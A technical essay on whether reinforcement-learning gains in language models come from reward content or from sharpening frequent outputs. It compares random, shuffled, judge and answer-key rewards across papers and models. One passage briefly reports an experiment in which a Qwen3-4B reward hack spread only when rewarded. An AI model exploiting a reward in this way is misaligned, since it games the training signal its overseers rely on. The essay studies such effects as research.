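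Experiments should use one set of samples to identify common responses and another to measure how their frequencies change. If a response with a probability of 0.25 happens to appear in four of eight samples, its probability seems to be 0.5. In the next eight samples it would appear twice on average, so its frequency would seem to fall even if training had no effect on it.

Psychologists have the same difficulty with repeated choices. If a person keeps choosing one option after both wins and losses, a model that allows only for learning from reward will fit this behaviour as strong learning from wins and weak learning from losses, when the person may simply tend to repeat past choices. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* (Sugawara and Katahira, 2021) used simulated choices to show that a model containing both processes can identify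 which one produced the data. *Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) modelled habits as depending on past actions alone, which reproduces the classic finding in humans and other animals that a habit can persist after its outcome has lost its value. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) varied how often people performed a response separately from its value, and found that frequency strengthened the habit. Both processes seem to be real in people, since *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that detected each of them. The parallel with language models is loose, because training a model on its own unselected samples does not, on average, strengthen the outputs it already produces often.

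### What each control holds fixed

Few researchers can list all of a language model's possible responses and measure the probability of each, so researchers usually compare whole training runs. The conclusions they can draw depend on which factors they hold constant between runs.

| Control | What stays the same | What changes | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss rewards | Prompts, starting model, algorithm | Rewards no longer depend on the response | Clipping, lucky runs, a different number of groups that produce an update |
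| Rewards shuffled within each group | The above, and the number of rewards in each group | Which response gets which reward | Clipping, lucky runs |
| Fine-tuning on unselected samples | Prompts, starting model | No scorer and no negative advantages | Sampling settings, repeated passes over one batch |
| Identical responses and rewards for two models | Prompts, responses, rewards | The starting model | The models differ in more than their response frequencies |
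| Reward for a deliberately rare response, compared with no such reward | Prompts, starting model, prior probability | Whether the response earns anything | The model may never sample it |
| Several random seeds | Everything except chance | The samples drawn | Large but infrequent gains need many seeds |
| Several model families | Prompts, rewards, algorithm | The models' habits and training data | Accuracy and habits change together |

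Coin-toss rewards, the most common of these controls, test whether the gain depends on information about correctness. *Probe with Participation Trophies* proves that they supply none. If the rewards and all training decisions are independent of the checker, replacing the checker with any other leaves the distribution of possible runs unchanged. Those decisions include when to stop and which model to keep, so a researcher who trains on random rewards and then reports the checkpoint with the best test score has used the correct answers to select it.

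Assigning rewards by coin toss also changes how often the model receives an update. On a problem that the model always solves, rewards for correctness produce no update, but coin tosses nearly always do. Shuffling the real rewards among the responses to each prompt avoids this difference. If three of eight responses are correct, three responses still receive a reward, and if all eight are correct, there is still no update.

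Fine-tuning a model on its own unselected samples tests whether it changes without reward. If the samples are drawn at a temperature of 1 without truncation, the expected first training step is zero, so any consistent change must come from another part of the procedure.

Training different models on identical responses and rewards shows that the starting model matters, as it did for the two OLMo 2 checkpoints. This doesn't isolate the effect of frequency, because the later checkpoint had also been trained on different text. Changing only the frequency would require something like the fine-tuning in the AIME experiment, which has its own side effects.

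The most direct test of the reward explanation is to reward a deliberately rare response and compare the result with a matching run without the reward. The experiment with the Qwen3-4B hack included such a run, and the hack spread only when it was rewarded. When a model fails to learn a rare response, the result is harder to interpret unless the researcher also reports how often the response appeared during training.

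Repeating runs with different seeds matters most when rewards are random. If only half of the runs improve, as at one OLMo 2 checkpoint, a researcher who does one run will miss the effect half the time, and one who does four will miss it about 6 percent of the time. Registering a comparison in advance, as Zhang did for the two sets of Python tests, stops a researcher from choosing a favourable run or measure afterwards.

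Testing several model families can show that an explanation fits only one of them. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a fine-tuned OLMo 3 with random rewards on 100 math prompts each. Qwen improved, but OLMo 3's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86 percent to about 32 percent by step 400. OLMo 3's entropy fell slightly, and its scores on general knowledge and instruction following dropped by only two or three points. Clay and colleagues attribute both models' results to sharpening, which helps or harms a model depending on how accurate it was beforehand.

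That account fits Qwen better than OLMo 3. If a model solves 86 percent of GSM8K problems, its most common answer is usually right, so making that answer more frequent should have raised the score. Some other change probably lowered it, unless the training prompts were hard enough that the model's common answers to them were wrong. The comparison with broad prompts is also confounded, because the researchers used 100 narrow prompts and 10,000 broad ones, so the narrow runs repeated each prompt far more often.

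### A judge's rewards compared with random ones

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used random rewards as a lower baseline and rewards based on the answer key as an upper baseline. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, with its long reasoning switched off, on 5,584 mathematics problems. Only the reward differed between runs. Each run used GRPO for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight samples per prompt.

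Agnihotri and Kapoor wanted to test a reward that came from a judge, a model with about 26 billion weights that estimates the probability that a response's final answer is correct. The judge is not given the correct answer. FuturixAI, the company where both researchers work, converted it from a general language model. The researchers asked the judge each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, then adjusted the probabilities with two parameters fitted on 1,024 labelled responses from other models. A second judge used the same underlying language model but took its estimate from next-token probabilities.

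Each model attempted every MATH-500 problem four times. A problem counts as "gained" if the starting model never solved it and the trained model solved it at least once, and as "lost" if the reverse is true.

| Reward | Accuracy | Solved within four attempts | Gained | Lost | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 85.2% | – | – | 837 |
| Coin toss | 72.8% | 85.8% | 25 | 22 | 863 |
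| Next-token judge | 75.5% | 88.4% | – | – | 856 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 88.4% | 31 | 15 | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 89.2% | 32 | 12 | 1,049 |

Training with random rewards gained 0.65 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from no training (p = 0.50). Training with the calibrated judge gained 4.0 points more than training with random rewards (95 percent interval 2.05 to 6.05) and matched training with the answer key. Because the runs used the same prompts, starting model and algorithm, this is good evidence that the judge's gain came from the content of its rewards.

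The longer responses also support this. Training with the calibrated judge or the answer key lengthened the average response by about a quarter, while random rewards barely changed it. The model didn't usually write such long responses to these problems. They weren't necessary for improvement either, because the next-token judge raised accuracy without them.

Agnihotri and Kapoor take the 31 gained problems as evidence that the model solved new problems instead of only sharpening old answers. This is doubtful because the random-reward run also gained 25. As in the earlier pass@k comparisons, chance alone produces both gains and losses, so comparing the two is more informative than counting gains. The random-reward run's 25 gains and 22 losses are what chance would produce. Training with the judge led to 31 gains and 15 losses, and a split that uneven would arise by chance only about 3 percent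 of the time. Compared with random rewards, training with the judge gained six more problems and lost seven fewer, so about half of its advantage came from keeping problems the model could already solve.

Its accuracy gains were 6.5 points on the harder problems (difficulty levels 4 and 5) and 2.6 points on the easier ones. The cause can't be inferred from this difference, because the starting model already solved 88 percent of the easier problems, which left less room to improve, and a policy gradient is strongest on problems where about half the samples succeed.

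The judge's scores within groups are closer to a crossed test. When only one of the eight responses was correct, the judge gave it the highest score 59.3 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for a random choice. A majority vote could hardly have picked out that response, so the reward did not simply follow frequency, at least on these prompts.

The researchers also trained the model for 50 steps on only the 1,758 problems that it had initially solved in at most three of eight attempts, so most of its attempts at each problem had been wrong. MATH-500 accuracy still rose to 75.3 percent with the answer key and 74.1 percent with the judge. The judge was less reliable on this set, giving correct responses an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41. The share of test problems solved within four attempts stayed at about 85 percent, so training had made the model more consistent on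 problems it could already sometimes solve. The researchers did not test random rewards on this set.

The main weakness is that each reward had a single training run. The reported p-value implies a range of roughly −1.2 to +2.5 points for the effect of random rewards, which covers uncertainty in the test but not variation between training seeds. When Agnihotri and Kapoor tested one checkpoint twice, the two scores differed by almost a point. The random run also updated the model on far more groups. In 57 percent of groups, all eight responses were right or all were wrong, so the answer key gave them identical rewards and produced no update. Eight coin tosses all match in fewer than 1 percent of groups. Shuffled rewards would have matched the answer-key run more closely.

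### When weak rewards appear to work

Random rewards improved Qwen3-1.7B only a little but improved some other models a great deal. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that weak rewards work when the model is already good at the task. They call this model–task alignment and measure it with pass@k. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps on mathematics or logic puzzles, with several kinds of reward. Operation and Counterfactual are two parts of KOR-Bench, a reasoning test designed to depend little on prior knowledge. SynLogic is a collection of 35 kinds of puzzle, and BBH is a set of multi-step reasoning tasks.

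| Test and model | Alignment | Before | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen | strong | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 69.4% |
| MATH-500, Llama | weak | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 37.7% |
| Operation, Qwen | strong | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 56.4% |
| Operation, Llama | strong | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 67.2% |
| Counterfactual, Qwen | strong | 17.2% | 79.6% | 30.8% | 16.3% |
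| Counterfactual, Llama | strong | 86.4% | 88.8% | 87.2% | 83.2% |
| SynLogic, Qwen | weak | 1.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% | 2.8% |
| SynLogic, Llama | weak | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| BBH, Qwen | weak | 45.2% | 62.7% | 32.7% | 33.6% |

Correct rewards improved every row, including those where the model had almost always failed. Qwen's rise from 1.5 to 42.6 percent on SynLogic is hard to explain as reinforcement of common outputs. Learning the answer format doesn't explain it either, because a reward for format alone left the score at 1.5 percent.

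Weak rewards helped mainly where alignment was strong. A researcher who had tested only Qwen on mathematics would have concluded that rewarding majority votes works nearly as well as rewarding correct answers. On SynLogic, however, majority votes gave a gain of 1.3 points, while correct answers gave 41.1. Including a task that the model usually fails is therefore an easy way to separate the effect of reward from that of frequency.

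Other unusual training methods followed the same pattern. Training Qwen on a single selected mathematics problem raised its MATH-500 score to 65.2 percent, not far below the 71.0 percent from the full dataset, but training on a single puzzle left it at 0.8 percent on SynLogic. Training only on failures reached 68.7 percent on MATH-500 but did not improve the SynLogic score, which reached 24.8 percent with training only on successes. When nearly every sample fails, making the failures less likely gives the model little information about which other response is right.

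Wu and colleagues also tested whether memorized problems could explain the results. Given the first 60 percent of a question, Qwen completed 21.2 percent of MATH-500 questions exactly, but neither model completed any from Operation or Counterfactual. Random rewards still raised Qwen's scores on both, so memorization isn't necessary for a gain. It could still account for part of the gain on MATH-500. Formatting could too, since the format reward alone raised Qwen's score there to 55.3 percent, close to the 57.5 percent from random rewards.

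Alignment is a useful but imprecise predictor. Wu and colleagues set no numerical threshold for strong alignment, and the starting scores do not neatly separate the strong rows from the weak ones. Qwen started with a higher score on BBH than on any of the tests classed as strong for it, yet random rewards lowered its BBH score by 12.5 points. Random rewards raised its score on SynLogic by 8.7 points, although that test was classed as weak. The paper also gives only one score for each combination of model, test and reward, without repeated seeds, so some of the random-reward results may be due to chance.

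In the same experiments, reward made a frequent habit rare. Before training, Qwen used code in 89.1 percent of its MATH-500 answers, and Shao and colleagues had found that it was less accurate when it did. Code use fell to 12.4 percent with rewards for correct answers but rose to 94.2 percent with random rewards and 96.7 percent with format rewards. Frequency can't explain the fall, because code was by far the more common style. Rewards for wrong answers also cut code use, to 28.1 percent, so it fell under both rewards that depended on the final answer.
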